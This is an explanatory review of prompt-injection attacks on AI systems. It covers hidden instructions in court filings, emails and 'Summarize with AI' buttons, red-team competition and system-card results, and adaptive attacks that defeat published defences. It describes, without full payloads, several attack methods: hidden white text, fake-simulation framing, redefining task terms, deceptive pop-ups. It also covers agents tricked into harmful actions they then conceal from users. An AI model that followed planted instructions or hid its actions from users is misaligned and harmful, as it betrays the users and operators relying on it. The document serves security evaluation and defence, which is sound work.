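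Companies can also instruct a visitor's AI assistant without hiding text in a document. Some websites offer a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens the assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft's security researchers report in *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) that some of these requests also tell the assistant to remember the site as a trusted source. Many assistants can store information from one conversation and use it in later ones. If the assistant stores this instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user asks for advice on something else.

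Microsoft examined links in emails over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including a security company. Free tools let any site add such a button. The text arrives as the user's own message, so even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would let it through. However, Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. It says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. Its examples of a ruined business and a misled parent are hypothetical.

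### Courts and criminals

On 24 July 2026, a plaintiff representing himself in a Connecticut court filed a motion with tiny white text telling any AI model to agree with him. Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side With Them* that the court noticed the text because the pages had an odd amount of white space. The court does not use AI to review filings, and the judge denied the motion after reading a printed copy. The plaintiff said he had been auditing the court's systems. He hid more messages, including a link to a cartoon clip, in later filings.

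On 6 August a Connecticut judge took away a litigant's right to file electronically because he had hidden prompt-injection text in his filings. The judge compared the text to a private word with the court that the other side can't hear, and held that the attempt was punishable even though it had failed, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*. The text could also have reached an AI tool used by the opposing lawyers. National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It* reports that the judge used AI-assisted tools to prepare the decision and said he had checked the results.

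A Brazilian labour court had dealt with a similar attempt in May. This court does run filings through an AI system, called Galileu, and two lawyers had hidden an instruction not to challenge their documents. Mondaq reports that the system caught the passage before it reached the model. The court imposed a fine of about 16,000 US dollars, a tenth of the disputed sum. The Connecticut attempt failed because there was no AI reviewer to fool, so it is not evidence of how well one would have resisted. In the Brazilian case, a filter did block a hidden instruction, but one written in text it could recognise.

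In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine described phishing emails whose senders had plainly criminal aims. They tried to deceive the recipient and, with hidden text, the recipient's AI assistant. These emails too are evidence of attempts. Even if an employee paid, an investigator would have trouble telling whether the AI summary or the visible email had persuaded them.

### Attacks that nobody reports

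None of these cases documents a loss that a victim suffered because an AI system followed hidden text, but such losses may have gone undetected. The court in Connecticut found the text through a layout error, and researchers found the résumés because they had access to the files and built a detector. If a hidden line changes a summary that still looks normal, the reader has no reason to open the source. A failed attack is more likely to be noticed, because the model may warn the user or produce something odd.

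Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 attacks succeed, and that people notice half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes. The record then contains 40 failures and two successes, so the success rate appears to be about 5% when it is really 20%.

Companies also choose what to publish. Forcepoint and other sellers of security products gain from alarming examples, and Microsoft's post on the summary buttons includes search commands for its own security products. A firm whose assistant has leaked a customer's data has an incentive not to publicise it. With a service like Deep Research, the provider may be the only party with logs that could show the leak. Outsiders usually can't check a vendor's claim that it knows of no attacks on customers.

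The web study is less exposed to these incentives, because it started from a public archive and counted by a stated rule. But it measures how often people write such text, not the risk to a particular user. If a tool summarised pages chosen at random from that archive and followed 3.9% of the injections it encountered, it would follow a known type of injection about once in three million pages. An attacker who emails a false invoice to a company's accounts department doesn't have to wait for a random visit, and can test different wordings on the same assistant before sending the invoice.

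## Red-team competitions and developers' own tests

In a red-team test, people or programs attack a system with its owner's permission, trying new wordings repeatedly as a real attacker would. Much of the public data on prompt injection comes from Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing and runs competitions with cash prizes. Developers publish further results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks.

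### What the attackers knew and what counted as success

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan competition with 464 participants and 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent carried out an ordinary task and came across text that the participant controlled, such as an email, a code comment or a web advertisement. In 18 scenarios the agent had tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation, in 15 it worked on programming tasks, and in eight it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

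In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox. To win, they must get the assistant to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

In most scenarios an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer kept the attack hidden from the user. Seven scenarios used only the first check and two used only the second, so 39 of the 41 scenarios required the agent to take a harmful action. In those 39, an assistant that merely repeated a false date from an email would have counted as secure, so these results provide almost no evidence about planted content.

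Participants knew much more than most real attackers would. They knew which action the agent had to take, and they could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and which tools the agent had already used. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any filters that normally protect their models. But each attack had only one chance to work, and the participant could not reply to the agent.

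Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for an attacker who knows less than the participants did. But the published rates average over all attempts, including beginners', and a skilled attacker would presumably succeed more often.

### Results in 2026 and in 2025

Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model in the test, to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover 37 scenarios, because the organisers left out four from a pilot round.

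More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85% on a standard test of scientific knowledge, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all 13 models, the correlation between capability and attack success was weak and could easily be due to chance. Attack success seemed to depend more on which company had trained the model.

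The requirement to hide the attack lowers these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. For Opus 4.5 the second share was only 23.7%, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times the published rate. Users are better off knowing that their assistant has sent money to a stranger, but knowing doesn't reverse the payment.

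*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Participants could attack directly, by typing to the agent, or indirectly, by planting text in outside data. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%.

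The competitions counted differently, so their results don't show that the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 27.1% to about 3% in a year. Dividing 62,000 by 1.8 million gives 3.4%, but the 2025 report puts the overall success rate at 12.7%. The report divides by the number of user sessions, and a session could presumably contain several attempts. The later competition also used different models and scenarios, and it required attackers to hide what they had done.

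The share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded is easier to compare. In 2025 it was 100% for every model. In 2026 it was 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but 35% for Opus 4.5, for which every attack failed in 24 of 37 scenarios. This looks like progress, although participants made only about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, compared with an average of about 82,000 per model in 2025. With more attempts, attacks might have succeeded in some of those 24 scenarios too.

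### Attacks that work on several models

After the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B failed against 53% of them and Opus 4.5 against 2.5%.

An attack's success on other models depended strongly on which model it had already beaten. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The 2025 competition had shown the same pattern. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, one that many models share.

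A simpler explanation is that some attacks are stronger than others, and only strong ones beat a robust model. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use against another, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. In either case, an attacker can practise on a substitute model, as with image classifiers. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, failed against 16% of the attacks.

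One family of attacks told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. These attacks worked with minimal changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant wrote all 63 successful versions.

Dziemian and colleagues plotted the number of successes against the number of attempts and got a nearly straight line for every model. The lines should have flattened if participants had been running out of weaknesses to exploit. The researchers take this as confirmation that even robust models remain vulnerable to sustained attack.

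But the count excluded only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario. Someone who found a working attack could change a few words and resubmit it as another success. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity, so a few people resubmitting variants could keep a line straight. The lines show that participants kept succeeding at much the same rate, but not that they kept finding new weaknesses.

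### Seven success rates for one model

Several teams have tested Opus 4.5 and found attack success rates ranging from 0.5% to 63%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, in which the success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Anthropic also tested the model as a browser agent, using an automated attacker with 100 attempts in each environment.

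| Test of Opus 4.5 | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 competition | Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
| 2026 competition | Scenarios broken at least once | 35% |
| Benchmark of strong attacks | Success within 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| Benchmark of strong attacks | Success within 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Benchmark of strong attacks | Success within 100 attempts | 63% |
| Anthropic's browser test, model alone | Attacks the model encountered that succeeded | 8.0% |
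| Anthropic's browser test, improved safeguards | Attacks the model encountered that succeeded | 1.4% |

All of these numbers are correct. The 0.5% includes every participant's clumsy first tries, whereas the benchmark consists of attacks already selected for their strength. Some rival models had rates as high as 92% on that benchmark. A company could quote the first row to sound secure, while one that sells protection could quote the fifth.

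### Why a hundred attempts achieve less than expected

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten attempts, fairly close to the measured 33.6%. For a hundred attempts it gives 99%, but the measured figure is 63%.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are harder to attack than others. If 37% of them resist every attack in the set, and each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success, the average success rate for one attempt is 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. The attacker would then succeed within ten attempts in about 34% of all scenarios, and within a hundred in 63%, because by then nearly all the vulnerable scenarios would have been breached. This simple model reproduces all three measured numbers almost exactly.

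Other mixtures would fit three numbers just as well, and real scenarios surely don't fall into two neat groups. Attempts can also resemble one another. If the model has learned to resist an idea, ten versions of that idea are little more likely to succeed than one.

Anthropic's later results show the same clustering. In a browser test of Claude Opus 5 without extra protection, the attacker had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and 3.7% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 31% of the scenarios. The attacker succeeded in only 11 scenarios (8.5%), where more than 40% of attempts worked.

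The 4.7% average therefore overstates the risk to an operator whose product resembles the strong scenarios and understates it for one whose product resembles a weak scenario, where an attacker with a hundred attempts is almost certain to succeed. An operator usually can't tell which kind of product they have without testing it.

### Anthropic's results with and without safeguards

The success rate of attacks on a model also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat took its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the system card of February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface and used extended thinking (writing out its reasoning before it acts), a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1%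 with them. These last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later tests of this kind. If this test also had 14 scenarios, attacks succeeded in three fewer of them with safeguards.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave results for that model and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one did. Both models used extended thinking in all tests.

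| Task | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Web browser, 10 attempts | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

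The safeguards in the first two rows are probes, which inspect incoming content before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In the browser test, Anthropic used "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But the two layers may well miss some of the same attacks. An instruction that looks like a normal part of the user's task could get past the probes, and the action it asks for could look normal to the classifier for the same reason.

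Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 in every row. In coding, however, Anthropic tested the new models with attacks that Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, had refined against a group of earlier models. If that group included Opus 4.8, part of the gap exists because the attacks were refined on it. This is a serious possibility because, in the competition results, attacks developed on weaker models often fail on stronger ones.

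The same problem affects comparisons over time. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% in coding, and the later Opus 4.8 had 7.03%. The newer model may have been weaker, but the attacks may also have become stronger in between, because Gray Swan designed Shade to keep improving.

### No successes in 129 browser scenarios

The result in the last cell of the table attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls the result a big deal because OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

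This result is mostly due to auto mode. Without it, attackers broke 11 of the 129 scenarios. Auto mode also reduced the number of broken scenarios from 81 to one for Opus 4.8, and from 71 to none for Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model that Anthropic offers to selected customers. Auto mode seems able to protect even a model that attackers can easily manipulate, at least against these attacks.

How much can we infer from a result of zero? Suppose the true share of breakable scenarios is p, and that Anthropic drew its 129 scenarios at random from all those that matter. The chance of breaking none is

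(1 − p)¹²⁹.

If p is 1%, this chance is 27%, so a clean result would be unsurprising. It falls to 5% when p is about 2.3%. By the usual standard, the test therefore rules out rates above 2.3% but not lower ones. When none of n trials succeeds, dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same limit.

Ten attempts on one scenario are not ten independent trials, as the clustering of successes shows, so we cannot divide 3 by the attacker's 1,290 total attempts to get a limit of 0.23%. We also cannot double the sample by adding the run without extended thinking, which had no successes either, because it used the same scenarios.

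Even the 2.3% assumes a random sample, and Anthropic chose the scenarios by hand. It kept them out of training, made sure the agent would see the attack in each one, and used attacks by professional red-teamers. These choices make the test harder than ordinary browsing, but the test doesn't measure how auto mode would do against attacks its designers hadn't thought of. Anthropic doesn't state whether the red-teamers revised their attacks with auto mode switched on, as an adaptive attacker would.

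A summariser would also benefit less than a browser agent, because it takes no actions for the classifier in auto mode to block. Only the probes could stop a hidden instruction from changing the summary.

OpenAI's statement and Anthropic's result don't contradict each other. OpenAI was describing how well anyone could hope to defend against every possible attack, whereas Anthropic was counting successes in one set of scenarios. OpenAI also uses an automated attacker that searches for injections against its own agent. This can find weaknesses for OpenAI to fix, but if it finds none, a better search still might. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, direct injections rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

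### Comparing models from different companies

The Opus 5 card compares different companies' models on a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Gray Swan chose these attacks because they worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6.

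Six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gave a rate of 4.8% for Opus 5, up from 2.0%, again with 15 attempts. The benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic had also switched on its standard classifiers for dangerous topics, which handed the task to Opus 4.8 for some requests. The rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model, but we can't tell how much of the increase comes from the additional attacks and how much from the new conditions.

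Fable 5.1 had a rate of 1.0%, the lowest of any model on the benchmark. Gray Swan ran 7,124 trials with it, and only five attacks succeeded, one of them against the older model that had taken over the task. With so few successes, two or three more or fewer would noticeably change the rate. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate of any other company's model, at 9.2%, and most of the remaining models were between 24% and 53%.

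A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but Gray Swan did not test the companies' models under equal conditions. Some of the differences favour Anthropic's rivals. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards against prompt injection but reached the other models through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

Other differences may favour Anthropic. Attackers tailor their attacks to the models in front of them, so models that were attacked in a competition do worse on the benchmark built from it. The Opus 5 card warns that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable for this reason, and the Fable 5.1 card leaves out all such models. Leaving them out may not remove the whole effect, since the 2025 competition found that models from the same company tend to share weaknesses. A new model could therefore score worse because its predecessor was a target.

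Companies that take part in the competitions also receive the successful attacks on their own models, partly so that they can train their next models on them. But a model trained on past attacks may resist similar attacks better than new kinds.

Anthropic proposed the 2026 competition and advised on its design. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the report, and Gray Swan works for several of the companies whose models it ranks. To make it harder to favour one model, the organisers hid the models' names from participants, shuffled the order for each person and involved the UK and US government institutes for AI security. Most of the attacks remain private because publishing them would help attackers, so outsiders can't fully check the results.

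Self-reporting creates a different problem, because a developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and a rate of 0% is better publicity than one of 31.5%. Anthropic published both. Its cards give separate results for each kind of task, with and without safeguards, and VentureBeat credits the Opus 4.8 card with a breakdown that other developers don't provide. If customers compared only the worst number in each company's card, publishing more results would make a company look less secure.

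### When attack sets grow old

A fixed collection of attacks becomes easier to resist over time, because developers learn what is in it or train against similar attacks. In 2025, most models tested on the benchmark from that year's competition failed in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. Anthropic has since stopped reporting results on that benchmark because its recent models were at or near the best possible score.

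These collections are also biased towards weak models, because organisers need successful attacks and most successes are against weak models. Of the 2,679 attacks in the 2026 set, only 44 came from successful attempts against Opus 4.5, while 344 came from attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks that beat weak models rarely beat strong ones, so a strong model will do well on such a set whether or not a determined attacker could break it. Choosing attacks that work on many models, as Gray Swan did for the newer benchmark, reduces this bias.

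A better test lets people attack the new model itself. Anthropic had offered rewards to outsiders who could break its earlier models, but it was still setting up the programme for Opus 5 when it published that model's card, so the card contains no results from live attackers outside the company. Gray Swan's competitions partly make up for this, and the one in 2025 included several models that their developers had not yet released. Such tests are needed because attacks on several published defences had reported success rates near zero until independent researchers adapted the attacks.

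In August 2026, Willison (2026) drew attention to one such attacker, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims that his attack on Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gets past auto mode 80% of the time. This is one researcher's figure for one attack on a coding agent, so it doesn't refute the browser result. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and can keep using it until Anthropic fixes the weakness.

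## Model-level defences tested against attackers who adapt

Anthropic's probes are among many defences that rely on a model to recognise or ignore injected instructions. Developers can mark the untrusted text in the prompt, train the model to ignore instructions in it, or screen it with a separate detector. In their first published tests, most of these defences kept the attack success rate near zero against a fixed set of attacks. When other researchers tailored attacks to the defence, the rate often rose above 90%.

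### Marking the untrusted text

Spotlighting makes untrusted text look different from the operator's instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions, each combined with an instruction not to obey anything in the marked text. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding converts the document into a code such as base64, which capable models can process directly.

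The Microsoft team tested these methods on 1,000 invented documents, each containing a variation of one simple attack that told the model to drop its task and return a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without protection, the attack succeeded on at least half of them. Delimiting cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to 0%. Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on four language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, although GPT-4 could handle it.

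Hines and colleagues warn that an attacker who learns the delimiters can insert their own. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) examines a version of spotlighting that places a marker after every eight characters of an email, and concludes that the markers work mainly by breaking up the tokens of familiar trigger phrases. If so, the model has not really learned where the untrusted text begins and ends, and an attacker could look for phrases that still work when broken up.

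### Training the model to rank its sources

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy gives the operator's instructions the highest priority, followed by the user's and then by text from tools such as web search. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. In the first, the instructions are compatible. For example, the researchers split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to write the requested poem. In the second, a lower-ranking instruction conflicts with a higher one, and the correct answer is what the model would have written without the lower one. They treated every instruction in a web page as conflicting.

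This training raised robustness by up to 63% on Wallace and colleagues' main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training. The model's general ability stayed about the same, but it refused more harmless requests on two tests where those requests were designed to look like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would probably still work.

Such training also makes labelling mistakes more serious. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives more influence to any text with a privileged label. If the surrounding software labels an attacker's text as the operator's, the training helps the attacker.

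### Fine-tuning on injected examples

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) puts the operator's prompt and the data in separate parts of the input, divided by reserved tokens, and a program removes imitations of those tokens from the data. The team also fine-tuned models on examples in which the data contained an extra instruction and the answer ignored it. Hand-written attacks then succeeded less than 2% of the time. On Llama, the success rate of attacks that another language model wrote and revised fell from 97% to 9%, but a gradient-guided search still succeeded 58% of the time. The team reported little or no loss of usefulness.

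StruQ's training shows the model only good answers. SecAlign also shows it the bad answer that the attacker wants. Let x be a prompt with an injection, y⁺ the answer to the user's request and y⁻ the answer to the injected one. Training minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ),

where π is the probability under the new model, π₀ the probability before training, σ the logistic function and β a constant. With β = 1, this loss starts at 0.69. Doubling the probability of the good answer reduces it to 0.41. If training also makes the bad answer a hundred times less likely, the loss falls to 0.005, so the model gains most by moving away from the attacker's answer. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, reported a 0% success rate for hand-written attacks and mostly below 10% for optimised ones, with usefulness about the same as before.

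Four of SecAlign's six developers later corrected the claim about usefulness. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that the method makes larger models substantially less useful, especially as agents. SecAlign's training examples always had the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent's prompt is often the user's request. One version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way completed only 15.5% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo and sometimes returned nothing. When the team put about half the injections at the beginning of the data instead, the model completed 84.5% of the tasks, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model. Fixed attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%.

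Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), a separate group, had already found in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that StruQ and SecAlign considerably reduced models' general ability, and that existing attacks still worked on both, as well as on the instruction hierarchy. Earlier tests had often used a single injected instruction. They also measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred the defended model's answers to those of a reference model. Because this measure is relative, it can miss a loss of ability that both models share.

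### Screening text with a separate detector

A detector examines text before the main model acts on it. PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard are small language models fine-tuned to classify text as harmless or as an attack. Google's Model Armor is a commercial filter.

Two other designs test how the text affects a model. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text, and raises an alarm if the model fails. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls, the data probably caused them.

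The main drawback of detectors is false alarms. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes a small detector trained on the user's question together with the retrieved text. On Rai's own test data, it caught 99.4% of attacks and flagged 2.6% of harmless texts. An early version of PromptGuard flagged 69% of the harmless texts because it reacted to ordinary instructions, such as those in a manual.

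Even a 2.6% false-alarm rate can be too high when attacks are rare. The web study by Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one page in 124,000. At that frequency, the detector would raise more than 3,200 false alarms for each page with an injection. It would raise far fewer per injection in a mailbox that criminals are targeting.

Jia and colleagues criticise developers who report only how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless text. An operator has to choose a threshold, and a detector that ranks well may still make many errors at every usable threshold. Rai's detector would be unsuitable for planted content at any threshold, since it caught almost none of the PoisonedRAG passages, which contain no instructions.

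### An old lesson from image classifiers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains how an image defence can look strong when it isn't. Suppose a developer adds a processing step whose output changes in jumps. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows it makes no progress, although images that fool the classifier still exist. An attacker who knows about the step can compute a useful gradient from a smooth approximation of it.

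The failure of a fixed attack reveals little about a defence, because the best possible attack might still succeed every time. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that research on language models has neglected this lesson. Many developers test their defences against collections of old attacks, and others run a general-purpose search for attacks with little compute and without adapting it to the defence.

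### Twelve defences, four kinds of search

In October 2025, Nasr's team, with members from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, examined 12 published defences. Ten target prompt injection: spotlighting, repeating the user's request after the data, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign, and the six detectors described above. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules.

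The researchers used four kinds of search. Each proposes an attack, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next proposal.

- Gradient search uses the model's internal calculations to choose better tokens. The team considers it unreliable for text and used it on only one defence, RPO.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by trial and error against the defended system.
- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of promising attempts, which a language model rewrites. It had up to 800 queries per scenario.
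- More than 500 people took part in a competition with 20,000 US dollars in prizes.

StruQ, which had a reported attack success rate below 2% for hand-written attacks, failed against adaptive attacks in every case tested. For Meta-SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker could make the model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without the defence. The attack redefined the terms of the original task, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary clarification.

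The table gives results for the other injection defences on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. An adaptive attack counts as successful if the evolutionary search found at least one working injection. "Tasks completed" refers to tasks run without an attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
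| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% |
| Repeating the request | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a worthless defence would have had a perfect result in that test. The adaptive search succeeded in three quarters of the same scenarios.

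PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two prompting methods add no robustness. This fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini the attack success rate was 47% with spotlighting and 75% without it, which looks like a real benefit. Some of that gap may be chance, because the results of the attack search varied a lot between runs. The researchers expect that a larger attack budget would break GPT-5 Mini in most scenarios.

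People and the automated search both attacked 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. A failed search can therefore mean that the search was poor. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a newer training defence, reports that an automated attacker earned no reward in most configurations. Such an attacker can't improve because it has no partial success to learn from. The paper does not count this as robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

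### Later tests by other researchers

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. In the tests by Shilov and colleagues, adaptive attackers reached more than 80% of their goals against SecAlign.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign on a small Qwen model. Attacks rarely succeeded against any of the three defences on 420 fixed cases, but adaptive attacks succeeded in up to 50% of cases. The 50% figure comes from only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, and the paper promotes a competing defence.

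In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked the model's output, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. A program can search for a secret it already has, but it would have no list of the false statements that might appear in a summary.

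Commercial defences seem to have improved. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports a test of Gemini Flash 3.6, with the provider's own protections, on the same 80 scenarios that Nasr's team used. An adaptive attacker with 25 queries per scenario succeeded in six of the 80. Against the unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nasr's search had succeeded within 13 queries in at least half of the scenarios. The two tests used different attackers and different models, so the defences may not account for the whole gap. The same paper found that defenders were less resistant to stronger attacking models.

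### Pop-ups that look harmless

Web agents often work from screenshots, which attackers can also exploit. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added pop-ups to copies of ten websites. The pop-ups look like ordinary sign-in requests, security checks or offers, but their buttons lead to a page or download that the attacker controls. The destination doesn't appear in the screenshot.

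The tests used two agents based on the same small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. One receives only screenshots, and the other also receives a list of the page's clickable elements. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and had ten rounds to revise each page. Averaged over all defences, about 92% of attacks then achieved their goal, such as a download or an attempted login.

That average is less informative than it looks, because the unrevised pages already succeeded 89.3% and 92.0% of the time on the undefended agents, and most defences hardly lowered those rates. The effect of adapting is visible only where a defence had worked at first, and the table gives the four clear cases.

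| Defence | Agent's input | Fixed pages | Revised pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshot and elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | Screenshot | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Screenshot | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard is a detector that examines screenshots. Nearly all of its alarms came from a check of image complexity, and for one agent, plain borders in the screenshots had triggered that check on most pages. Its early success therefore depended partly on an incidental feature of the test, much as an image classifier can depend on a non-robust feature. DeAction compares each proposed action with the user's task, and In-Context Defense adds examples of cautious behaviour to the prompt.

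Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector called WARD on their attack pages. Successful attacks fell to 0%, but the detector then flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one agent and 76.7% for the other. The 0% appears to come from the test on fixed pages, because the comparison rates come from that test. If so, nobody has yet tried to adapt an attack to the retrained detector.

### What an imperfect defence is worth

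Defenders can argue that a defence needn't stop every attacker to be useful, because it still makes attacks take more effort. Nasr's results give a rough measure of how much more. In scenarios where the search succeeded, it needed a median of 14 queries against the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and 37 against Meta-SecAlign, a fine-tuned version of the same model. Adding PIGuard raised the median to 93. These figures leave out the scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the added effort.

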